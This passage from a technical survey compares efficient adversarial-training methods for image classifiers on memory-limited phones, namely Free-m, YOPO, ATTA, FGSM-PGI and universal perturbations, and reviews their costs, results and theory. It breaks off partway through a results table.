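In simulations by Tang and colleagues, swapping could take up most of the training time. Their method, which splits the model into parts that fit in memory, was 1.9 to 10.8 times as fast as training the whole model with swapping.

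Faster processors make the problem worse if storage doesn't keep up. Feng, Zhou and Wang (2026) calculated in *SlackSwap* that from NVIDIA's 2015 Titan X graphics card to its later H100, peak computing speed grew 141-fold, while the speed of the connection to the computer's main memory grew only 3.9-fold. Swapping used to finish while the computation ran, but now the computation has to wait for it. Zhu and colleagues explain that a phone's processors usually share one memory. Phones therefore can't use main memory for the overflow, and the data have to go to flash storage.

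The order in which layers run is known in advance, so a program can hide some of the delay by fetching data before a layer needs it, as the training software of Moon and colleagues does. On iPhones, iOS ends an app that exceeds its memory limit instead of swapping out its data. In federated learning, the server would then lose that phone's work for the round.

### Trading time for memory

The simplest way to reduce the memory activations take is to process fewer images at once. A program can split a minibatch into microbatches, add up their gradients and update the weights once at the end. This suits adversarial training because each image has its own perturbation, so the program can attack each microbatch separately. The number of operations stays the same, but a graphics processor is less efficient with fewer images, so training slows by an amount that depends on the device.

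Microbatches also complicate batch normalisation, because its mean and variance then come from fewer images. In ordinary training, Sohoni and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with microbatches of 10 instead of 100, but a clear loss with 4 or 2. Microbatches of 10 would reduce the memory for WideResNet-28-2 from 405 MB to about 56 MB.

Checkpointing keeps the activations of only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which gives the same results as normal training. Sohoni and colleagues calculated that checkpointing could cut the activation memory of WideResNet-28-2 by a factor of 5.8 with 30% more computation. On the iPhone, it lowered the peak memory of Geyko and colleagues' language model by 22% to 47% and lengthened training by 18% to 30%.

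Adversarial training can increase the extra compute that checkpointing requires. Checkpointing adds up to one forward pass to every backward pass, so with PGD-10 the compute for a training step could rise from 23 to 34 forward passes, an increase of 48%. If the attack passes fit in memory without checkpointing, only the weight update needs it, and the compute rises to 24 forward passes, an increase of 4%.

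A third option is to compress the activations. *DAF* (Liu, Leng et al., 2025) stores them with fewer bits, depending on how much each activation matters, and restores them for the backward pass. When training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 on a Jetson AGX Xavier, it reduced memory from 1,196 to 52 MB, a factor of 22.9, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.7%. The 52 MB can hardly include both the weights and their gradients, which take about 45 MB each for this network at the usual precision.

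Compression takes time too. Packing and unpacking the values added 60 milliseconds, or about a fifth, to a 282-millisecond training step. Choosing the number of bits requires scanning every activation, which can take as long as the original computation if the software is not built for the device. Liu and colleagues wrote faster routines for phones and Jetson boards. When time was limited instead of memory, their system trained up to 3.2 times as fast as the standard method.

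They did not test adversarial training, but the equations for a linear layer give some reason to think that compressing activations would work there too. The gradient that the attack follows depends on the full-precision weights and not on the compressed activations, so rounding errors affect only the weight gradients. This doesn't hold for batch normalisation in training mode or for other layers whose input gradients depend on stored values.

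Microbatches, checkpointing and compression don't reduce the memory needed for weights, gradients and momentum. For VGG16, that memory is 183 MB, three times the 60 MB limit. A program can save some of it by dropping momentum, updating each layer as soon as its gradient is ready, and then reusing the gradient's memory. But the weights alone take 61 MB, which is still over the limit. This method also can't be combined with microbatches, which have to collect the gradients of all layers before the update.

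Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve that, and it did not reduce accuracy in Sohoni and colleagues' tests of ordinary training. Combining 16-bit numbers with microbatches, checkpointing and a network in which most weights are zero cut their total for WideResNet-28-2 from 404.8 to 6.7 MB and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A robust model might lose more accuracy, since it needs extra capacity and removing weights reduces capacity.

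## Sharing one backward pass between attack and training

PGD training runs the network forward and backward for each attack step, then does so once more to update the weights. Shafahi and colleagues' free adversarial training uses every backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. YOPO, another method, skips most of the network in most attack steps. In the original experiments, both methods were several times faster than PGD training and produced models that were about as robust. However, much of the speed-up came from making fewer passes over the training data, which is little help on a phone that makes only one pass.

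### Free adversarial training line by line

A standard weight update already computes nearly everything an attack step needs. To get the gradients of the first layer's weights, the backward pass computes the gradient at that layer's output. One more multiplication, by that layer's weights, gives the gradient at the pixels. In VGG16, the first layer accounts for 1.8 million of the 314 million multiply-adds in a forward pass, so the extra multiplication adds about 0.2% to the computation in a training step.

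Free adversarial training, or Free-m, uses this extra gradient for the attack. The program starts with δ = 0. For each minibatch, it repeats four steps m times:

1. Run x + δ forward, then run one backward pass to get both the weight gradient g = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y), averaged over the minibatch, and the input gradient h = ∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y).
2. Update the weights: θ ← θ − τ · g, where τ is the learning rate.
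3. Move the perturbation: δ ← δ + ε · sign(h).
4. Clip each pixel's change to the range from −ε to +ε.

Minibatch replay means training on the same minibatch m times in a row. It is necessary because one backward pass gives only one attack step, which is a weak attack. With replay, each step builds on the previous one.

Replaying each minibatch m times would multiply the work by m, so Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m. If standard training takes 200 epochs, Free-8 makes 25 passes over the data and updates the weights eight times on each minibatch, which keeps the total number of updates the same.

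The program doesn't reset δ between minibatches. Each image in a new minibatch starts with the perturbation from the image in the same position in the previous minibatch, even though the two images are unrelated.

### One minibatch, three replays

Suppose a minibatch has one image with two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4). A linear model with weights w gives it the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A high score is correct, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). With q = 1 / (1 + eˢ), the weight gradient is −q · (x + δ) and the input gradient is −q · w. ε is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the perturbation δ starts at (+0.1, −0.1), carried over from the previous minibatch.

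In the first replay, the perturbed image is (0.6, 0.3), its score is 0.57 and q is 0.36. The weight gradient is (−0.22, −0.11), so the weights rise by half of that. The input gradient is (−0.36, +0.04), so the first pixel's change goes down by 0.1 and the second's goes up by 0.1. The next two replays work the same way:

| Replay | Weights | δ | Perturbed image | Input gradient | New weights | New δ |
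|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, −0.10) | (+0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.3) | (−0.36, +0.04) | (1.11, −0.05) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1.11, −0.05) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | (−0.41, +0.02) | (1.20, +0.03) | (−0.1, +0.1) |
| 3 | (1.20, +0.03) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.4, 0.5) | (−0.45, −0.01) | (1.28, +0.12) | (−0.1, 0) |

The perturbation carried over from the previous minibatch raised the score from 0.46 to 0.57, so the first update trained on an easier image than the original. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) saw little reason to expect a perturbation from one minibatch to suit the next.

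A step of ε from one edge of the budget reaches only the middle, so the second update trained on the unaltered image. A pixel that starts at the wrong edge needs two steps to reach the right one. With m = 2, training moves to the next minibatch before the pixel gets there, which is probably one reason Free-2 was much less robust than Free-4.

In the third replay, the first pixel has the worst possible change, but the second pixel's change has the wrong sign. That change came from a gradient computed when w₂ was still negative, and the weight update from the same pass then made w₂ positive. The score is 0.494, close to the 0.489 that the worst perturbation would have given, because a weight that has just changed sign is still close to zero.

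### What "free" leaves out

The attack in Free-m is always one weight update behind. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, call this the "stale gradient" problem and expect it to matter more when the steps are large. The new weights are computed using the old perturbation, and the new perturbation may not be the worst one for them.

FreeLB avoids the lag by keeping the weights fixed during the attack. It adds up the weight gradients from all K attack steps and makes one update at the end, as if the minibatch were K times larger. Each update needs K full passes, so FreeLB takes about as much computation as PGD. It perturbs the numerical representations of words in a language model to improve accuracy on ordinary text. It raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

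Free-m also trains on fewer different images for the same amount of computation. Shafahi and colleagues worried that a model might forget a class if all the informative images of that class came early in an epoch. To measure the effect of replay alone, they trained on clean images with different values of m. Small values lowered accuracy slightly and large ones drastically. Even with m = 16, the models were more accurate on clean images than models trained with PGD-7, so replay alone doesn't explain all the clean accuracy that Free-8 loses.

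Free-m saves computation only if training can use fewer epochs. For each minibatch, Free-8 requires the computation of eight standard training steps. PGD-7 requires the computation of 5.7 steps, or eight if the program computes unnecessary weight gradients during the attack. One pass through the data therefore takes at least as much computation with Free-8 as with PGD-7.

### The original results

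Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks, a family of large image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under PGD-20:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
| Free-2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
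| Free-4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.64% | 767 |
| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| Free-10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 | 59.27% | 25.15% | 776 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

Free-8 took almost exactly as long as standard training and about a seventh as long as PGD-7. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly more robust than PGD-7 and slightly less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 it was better on both measures. Clean accuracy fell with every increase in m, while robust accuracy stopped rising after m = 8.

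Other researchers got similar figures. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Free-8 reached 85.87% clean and 46.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a slightly deeper network.

Free training had a small lead over PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein found the free-trained model less robust than the PGD-trained one under AutoAttack. In a 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao, which used a smaller network, Free-m reached 44.34% accuracy under the same attack.

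The method's main attraction in 2019 was that it made robust training possible on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier teams had used 53 or 128 data-centre graphics cards for this. Shafahi and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on one workstation with four. With a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the one for CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
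|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free-2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free-4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free-6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free-8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

Beyond m = 4, both kinds of accuracy fell, so the best m depends on the dataset and someone has to search for it.

Compared with free training, PGD also did better on ImageNet than on the smaller images. With ε = 4/255 on ResNet-50, PGD-2 gave 64.1% clean accuracy and 36.3% under PGD-100, compared with 60.2% and 31.8% for Free-4, but took 3.5 times as long to train. Free-4 nearly closed the gap when it used the much deeper ResNet-152, which takes 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50. That was still faster than PGD-2 on ResNet-50, but a device short of memory can't train the larger network.

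### When PGD gets a shorter schedule too

In these comparisons, PGD made as many passes over the data as standard training, about eight times as many as Free-8. Wong and colleagues looked for the fewest passes each method needs to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random starts. They raised the learning rate steadily during the first half of training and lowered it during the second, which makes networks learn in far fewer passes, and they used lower-precision arithmetic.

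PGD-7 reached it in 10 epochs of 105 seconds each. Free-8 needed 80 epochs of 13 seconds each. Wong and colleagues counted each replay as an epoch, so this was also 10 passes over the data at 105 seconds each. Both methods took about 17 and a half minutes, so there was no longer a sevenfold speed-up.

A more efficient PGD program than the one tested might even have done better. Each PGD-7 epoch took eight times as long as a standard-length epoch, which suggests that the tested program computed unnecessary weight gradients during the attack.

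On ImageNet, Free-4 made 23 passes over the data. Adding the other techniques that Wong and colleagues used for fast ImageNet training lowered Free-4's accuracy.

### YOPO: attack steps through the first layer only

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) builds on the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. The paper treats adversarial training as a game between two players, one choosing the weights and the other the perturbation, and derives conditions for the best play from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in control theory. In these conditions, the perturbation appears only with the first layer's weights.

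The practical method, YOPO, follows from the chain rule. If f is the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, then

∇δ L = p · ∂f(x + δ)/∂δ

Computing p takes a forward and backward pass through the whole network, but computing the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n computes p at the current perturbation and holds it fixed for n attack steps. It does this m times, adding up the weight gradients, and then updates the weights once.

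Zhang and colleagues count m full passes for the m × n attack steps in YOPO-m-n, whereas PGD needs a full pass for every step. YOPO-5-2, for example, takes ten attack steps with five full passes. In practice, m × n had to be slightly larger than the number of PGD steps it replaced.

The full passes also supply the weight gradients, so each costs as much as a standard training step. If φ is the first layer's share of a forward pass, and each cheap step runs that layer forward and backward, the cost relative to standard training is

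m · (1 + 2nφ/3)

For VGG16, φ is 0.0056, so YOPO-5-3 takes 5.06 times as much computation as standard training, compared with 7.7 times for an efficient PGD-10 and 11 times for an inefficient one. The first-layer updates account for about 1% of YOPO-5-3's total.

### How YOPO compares with Free-m and PGD

Zhang and colleagues describe Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1, with one full pass per attack step, except that Free-m updates the weights after every pass, while YOPO waits until the end of the minibatch. They preferred to wait because momentum carries part of each update over to the next. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if momentum builds up over several versions of the same images. Waiting also means that the attack always uses the current weights.

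They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was slightly more robust than Free-8 and took 71% as long. Shafahi and colleagues replied that the larger network and minibatches in this comparison raise robustness by themselves. With the same network and minibatches of 256, Free-10 reached 48.03%, so the two methods are about equally robust.

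YOPO-5-3 was also 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10, partly because it trained for 40 epochs instead of 105. Each epoch took 11.9 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 25.8 with PGD-10, a factor of 2.2, and the shorter schedule accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6. The cost formula predicts a factor of 2.2 per epoch if the PGD program computes unnecessary weight gradients. Against a program that skips them, the advantage would shrink to about 1.5.

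A fairer test trained every method for 105 epochs with the TRADES loss. TRADES with YOPO-3-4 took 259 minutes and reached 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20, while ordinary TRADES with ten attack steps took 633 minutes and reached 44.50%. The 2.4-fold speed-up came entirely from shorter epochs. The YOPO version updated the weights using only the final perturbation, because adding up gradients from the earlier ones had not helped.

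It is less clear why the first-layer steps work. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pointed out that the first layer in Zhang and colleagues' networks is linear. The gradient of a linear layer's output doesn't depend on its input, so with p fixed, all n steps go in the same direction. If each step raises a pixel by 2/255, three steps raise it by 6/255, just as one step of that size would. YOPO-5-3 is then five ordinary attack steps of triple size, with their weight gradients also used for training. The control theory doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes a smoother loss than ReLU networks have.

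Large steps can still be effective. On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.27% accuracy under a PGD-40 attack, using five full passes per minibatch. Training with PGD-40 reached 96.56% but took more than five times as long to get to this level, while training with PGD-10 reached 77.00%. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so small steps need many repetitions to cover it.

Neither Free-m nor YOPO can use the lighter attack passes that save memory in PGD training, because each of their full passes also produces weight gradients and must keep the activations. On the phone with 60 MB free for VGG16, 30 updates with YOPO-5-3 take 150 full passes and about 48 seconds of swapping, compared with 106 seconds for ordinary PGD-10 and 26 seconds for PGD-10 with light attack passes. Thirty updates with Free-8 would need 10 seconds of swapping, the same as standard training, but would cover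 fewer than four minibatches.

### The theory of simultaneous updates

Adversarially trained networks are often far more robust on their training images than on new ones, a difference called the generalisation gap. Free-m uses a weaker attack than PGD but does about as well on test images. One proposed explanation is that changing the weights and perturbations together keeps this gap small.

The argument uses a property called algorithmic stability. Suppose the same procedure trains two models on datasets that differ in a single example. If the expected difference in their worst-case loss is small on every possible input, the procedure is stable, and the expected generalisation gap can't be larger than that difference.

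Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, applied this idea to min-max problems in general. They compared simultaneous updates with solving the inner maximisation completely before each weight update. Simultaneous updates had the better bound on the generalisation gap if the two sides learned at similar rates and the inner problem was strongly concave, meaning that the loss has a single peak and curves down from it at some minimum rate. When the loss can have many peaks, as it can in a neural network, they could bound the gap only for simultaneous updates.

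In their analysis, simultaneous updates are not always better. In some simple problems, the gap grew exponentially with the number of steps. Their neural network experiments used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The gap was small with one inner step per outer step and large with 100.

*Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) extended the argument to Free-m without assuming a single peak. Its proof examines how quickly two training runs diverge when their data differ in one example. If each run finds the exact worst perturbation, even nearly identical weights can lead to perturbations at opposite edges of the budget, so every update can push the runs apart by a fixed amount. In Free-m, both runs start from the same perturbation and change it by gradient steps,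 so the perturbations stay close as long as the weights do.

With T updates and n training examples, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds on the gap are

- **exact worst case:** (T/n)^(a/(a+1))
- **Free-m:** T^(b/(b+1)) / n

where a = βc and b = βc · (1 + βc/m + αεψβ)^(m−1). Here β measures how quickly the gradients can change, c sets the size of the weight updates, α sets the size of the attack steps, and 1/ψ is the smallest length the input gradient may have. If a and b were both 1, and T and n both 50,000, the first bound would be 1 and the second 0.004. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 says nothing.

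But b can be far larger than a. Cheng and colleagues measured input gradients with lengths as small as about 0.001, which makes ψ about 1,000. With ε = 0.5, full-sized attack steps, m = 4, and β and c set to 1 for illustration, b exceeds 100 million. The second bound is then also about 1, so it no longer has an advantage over the first.

The proof also makes assumptions that differ from practice:

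- The loss is smooth, which is not true of networks with ReLU.
- The weight updates shrink steadily during training.
- The budget limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.
- The program draws a new random δ for every minibatch, whereas the original Free-m keeps the old one.

The bound for the exact worst case also may not describe PGD. PGD-10 takes a fixed number of gradient steps from a random start, as Free-m does, so the argument for Free-m seems to apply to it too. Cheng and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for training with a single attack step. They note that they compare upper limits on the gap, not the gap itself.

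### Does a smaller gap mean a more robust model?

The gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was certainly smaller with Free-m. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel:

| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| Single step | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| Free-2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 |
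| Free-4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free-8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |

The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank by 44 points from PGD-10 to Free-8, but robust accuracy on test images rose by only 4.5 points. Most of the change came from lower accuracy on the training images. Free-2 also had a small gap, but it was the least robust model. Single-step training had a large gap despite its favourable bound, so the theory doesn't explain the pattern well.

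The improvement on test images appears to be real. Free-trained models also resisted Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, better than PGD-trained models did, so misleading gradients can't explain the improvement.

With the per-pixel limit, combining Free-4 with TRADES reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but robust accuracy on test images fell from 50.4% to 49.8%. With a limit on the perturbation's total length, robust accuracy on test images rose from 66.3% to 68.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.6% to 40.0% on CIFAR-100.

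The gap may close because of fewer passes through the data rather than simultaneous updates. All the methods made the same number of weight updates, so PGD-10 went through the data 200 times and Free-8 only 25 times. Fewer passes give the model less opportunity to memorise each image. Running PGD for 25 epochs would help separate the two explanations. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) showed that stopping early, averaging the weights over time, and cycling the learning rate also make training more stable in theory.

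The results of Wong and colleagues support the simpler explanation. With their short schedule, PGD-7 reached 82.46% clean and 50.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 69 minutes, while Free-8 reached 78.38% and 46.18% in 21 minutes. Free-8 was still faster, but PGD-7 no longer overfitted enough to lose its robustness advantage.

Little of this theory covers data spread over many devices. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) analysed adversarial training in a decentralised network and found that the bound on the gap grows with the perturbation size and the number of training steps. Their proof requires a convex loss, which excludes deep networks. Phones also hold far less data than these experiments used. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap shrank faster with Free-m than with PGD as they added training data, but their smallest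 training set had 10,000 images.

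## Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Free-m starts each image from the perturbation of an unrelated image in the previous minibatch. From the second epoch on, the perturbation found for the same image in the previous epoch is a better start. PGD training discards that perturbation. ATTA and FGSM-PGI keep it, and one new attack step then achieves much of what ten steps would without it. The stored perturbations take up little space on a phone with a few hundred small images. But a client that goes through its data only once has nothing to reuse, unless many images share one perturbation.

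### Why an old perturbation still works

A model's weights usually change only a little in one epoch, so most inputs that fooled it an epoch ago still fool it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks transfer well between models from neighbouring epochs of the same training run.

A linear model helps to explain this. Suppose three pixels have weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1, and the attacker wants to raise the weighted sum. The best perturbation is (+ε, −ε, +ε). An epoch later, the weights are 0.8, −0.6 and −0.05, so the third sign is wrong. The old perturbation now raises the sum by (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.05) · ε = 1.35ε, while the best new one would raise it by 1.45ε. The old one still has 93% of the best one's effect, even though a third of its signs are wrong, because a weight that has just changed sign is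 still close to zero, as in the Free-m example.

For a neural network, the input gradients replace the weights in the argument for reusing perturbations. The argument holds only if these gradients change little between two visits to the same image, so a high learning rate weakens it.

### ATTA: one attack spread over many epochs

Zheng and colleagues' method, ATTA, stores a perturbation for every training image. ATTA-k takes k attack steps each time an image comes up, and k can be as low as 1. For each minibatch, the program

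1. loads the images and their stored perturbations
2. crops and flips both in the same way
3. takes k attack steps from there against the current weights, staying within the budget
4. updates the weights on the perturbed images, with the ordinary loss or with TRADES
5. reverses the flip and the crop, and stores the new perturbations.

After ten epochs of ATTA-1, an image's perturbation has gone through ten steps, as in PGD-10, but each step used slightly different weights.

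The second and fifth steps are necessary because training programs usually augment the data, changing each image a little in every epoch. For CIFAR-10, they commonly pad each image by 4 pixels on every side, crop a random 32 by 32 square from the resulting 40 by 40 image, and mirror half of the squares. ATTA's code loads the padded images, so a stored perturbation can keep a fixed place in the 40 by 40 frame.

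Suppose the crop in one epoch starts at column 2 of the padded image, counting from 0, and the program doesn't mirror it. A pixel in column 10 of the padded image then appears in column 8 of the crop. If the next epoch's crop starts at column 6 and the program mirrors it, the same pixel appears in column 31 − (10 − 6) = 27. Without realignment, this pixel's perturbation would stay in column 8, which now shows column 29 of the padded image. Pixels that fall outside a crop keep their older perturbation. An average crop covers about 87% of the original image, so most pixels get a new step in every epoch.

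In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported 12 to 14 times less training time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with comparable robustness, and up to 7.2% higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Using fewer attack steps can explain only part of that speed-up, because going from ten steps to one reduces the computation per epoch by a factor of 23/5 = 4.6, or 5.5 if the program computes unnecessary weight gradients. On CIFAR-10, a shorter schedule presumably accounts for the rest. The example commands in the published code test a CIFAR-10 model from epoch 38, whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained with PGD-10 for 105 epochs. Wong and colleagues' work with short schedules suggests that PGD training could have saved much of the same time, so the 12-fold figure is now mainly of historical interest.

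A later method, ATAS, also adapts the step size to each image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that images with large input gradients are more likely to cause catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in single-step training. ATAS therefore takes smaller steps on those images.

### Starting a single step from the past

In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at the same idea while studying catastrophic overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training lost its robustness at about epoch 20 and FGSM with a random start at about epoch 70, while PGD-2 training stayed robust throughout. PGD-2 amounts to FGSM from a start that one earlier step has already made adversarial. Reusing a perturbation from earlier in training avoids the extra computation of that step.

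Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions:

- **FGSM-BP** starts from the perturbations of the previous minibatch, which belong to unrelated images, as in Free-m.
- **FGSM-EP** starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, as ATTA-1 does.
- **FGSM-MEP** also keeps a running total of the gradient signs from all earlier epochs.

With η for the stored start and g for the running total, FGSM-MEP computes

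s = sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y))

δ = Π(η + α · s)

g ← μ · g + s

η ← Π(η + α · sign(g))

The model trains on x + δ, and the next epoch starts from the new η. Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.3, and with that value the equations, taken literally, give the running total no influence. The total can never exceed 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1.43 in size, so earlier signs contribute at most 0.3 × 1.43 = 0.43, which can't outweigh a new sign of +1 or −1. The new η therefore equals δ, and FGSM-MEP is the same as FGSM-EP. The two versions got different scores, however, so either the program added up something other than signs, or the difference is chance variation between runs.

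### How much the regulariser contributes

FGSM-PGI also adds a term to the training loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖²

Here f is the model's output, η is the attack's initial perturbation, and λ is 10. The extra term penalises the model for giving different outputs before and after the attack step. This smooths the model around each image and makes it resist both the old perturbation and the new one.

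Jia and colleagues tested each start with and without this regulariser, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are for the best model saved during each run, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

| Start of the single step | Clean, without regulariser | Robust, without regulariser | Clean, with regulariser | Robust, with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.81% | 37.07% | 84.41% | 46.80% |
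| Previous minibatch (FGSM-BP) | 86.51% | 43.30% | 83.15% | 47.47% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 85.97% | 43.39% | 82.75% | 47.94% |
| All epochs (FGSM-MEP) | 86.33% | 43.99% | 81.72% | 49.00% |

FGSM-MEP took 51 minutes to train without the regulariser and 73 with it. PGD training took 265 minutes and reached 82.32% clean and 48.68% robust accuracy, so FGSM-MEP with the regulariser matched its robustness in just over a quarter of the time.

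Much of FGSM-PGI's gain in robust accuracy came from the regulariser, which added 4 to 5 percentage points to each version but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. With the regulariser in place, starting from past perturbations instead of random ones added only 0.7 to 2.2 points. Without it, the past perturbations mattered more. The model with random starts ended up with no robustness, while those that started from past perturbations remained robust.

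It also made little difference whether the old perturbation came from the same image. FGSM-BP carries over nothing specific to an image, yet it was within half a point of FGSM-EP. Transfer between epochs therefore can't be the main reason FGSM-PGI works.

The regulariser accounts for all the extra time. Single-step training takes as long as 5 forward passes per minibatch. The regulariser adds a second backward pass, through the outputs for x + η. This raises the total to 7, an increase of 40%, if the program keeps the attack's forward pass. The measured increase was 43%. Keeping that pass also means storing a second set of activations, as with TRADES. A program could avoid this by treating the old outputs as constants, but the regulariser would then be slightly different.

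Jia and colleagues also offer a proof that their starting perturbation leads to faster convergence than a random one, but its assumptions don't fit the method. The proof assumes that the total length of the attack step is at most ε. A step that changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by ε has a length of √3,072 · ε, about 55 times that limit.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adjusts the influence of past perturbations according to how well they fooled the model. It also averages the model's weights over time, with a varying decay rate because some earlier versions of the model are not robust. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still lists reusing past perturbations among the remedies for catastrophic overfitting.

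The idea is also used outside robust image classification. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a training method that keeps one set of adversarial variables from minibatch to minibatch and updates it three times on each. For evaluation, the method starts from a new set and takes more steps, because the old set might have become stuck during training and no longer produce high losses. For the same reason, a perturbation carried through training is not a reliable test of a robust classifier.

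### How much storage the perturbations need

One perturbation per image takes up

images × values per image × bytes per value

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 one has 150,528.

| Data | Images | In 32-bit numbers | In 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 614 MB | 154 MB |
| One client, 32 × 32 images | 500 | 6 MB | 1.5 MB |
| One client, 224 × 224 images | 500 | 301 MB | 75 MB |
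| All of ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 1.28 million | 771 GB | 193 GB |

FGSM-MEP needs twice as much memory because it stores both η and g. Storing perturbations for CIFAR-10 images padded to 40 by 40 pixels takes 960 MB instead of 614 MB.

The last row shows why Jia and colleagues tested only FGSM-BP on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, FGSM-BP reached 34.93% accuracy under PGD-50 after 64 hours of training, compared with 33.08% for Free-4 after 128 hours.

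Eight bits per value should be precise enough to store a perturbation. They allow 256 levels between −8/255 and +8/255, so neighbouring levels are about a sixteenth as far apart as the brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

A phone can keep the perturbations in flash storage and load only those for the current minibatch into memory. For 32 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, these take 19 MB in 32-bit numbers or 5 MB in 8-bit ones. At the 1.5 GB per second that Tang and colleagues list for the A12, reading 19 MB takes 13 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time for a training step on images of this size.

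So a phone can have enough storage for ATTA or FGSM-EP, but these methods help only from the second pass over the images onwards. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, a client makes nearly four passes over its images per round and could reuse each perturbation two or three times. A client that makes a single pass would store 500 perturbations and reuse none of them that round. It could keep them for a later round, but they might be stale by then.

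### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation works on many different images, so it doesn't depend on any of them coming up again. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, trained models against a single perturbation of this kind:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own δ. Here the maximum is outside the average, so all images share one δ, chosen to maximize their average loss.

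This greatly reduces the computation the attack needs, because there is only one perturbation to improve and every minibatch can contribute a step to it. The original version alternated between updating the weights and updating δ, which doubled the training time. A faster version computed both gradients in the same backward pass and took almost no longer than standard training. Shafahi and colleagues later developed this version into free adversarial training.

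Sharing weakens the attack, though, because different images need different changes to δ. In a linear model with two classes, the perturbation that lowers the score of every image in one class raises the score of every image in the other. An image of the first class might have a gradient of +0.03 at some pixel and an image of the second class −0.03. The average is zero, so neither image gets the change that would lower its score.

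Shafahi and colleagues measured what this costs, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. Their universal attack added the same perturbation to every test image, while PGD-20 computed a new one for each:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under a universal perturbation | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
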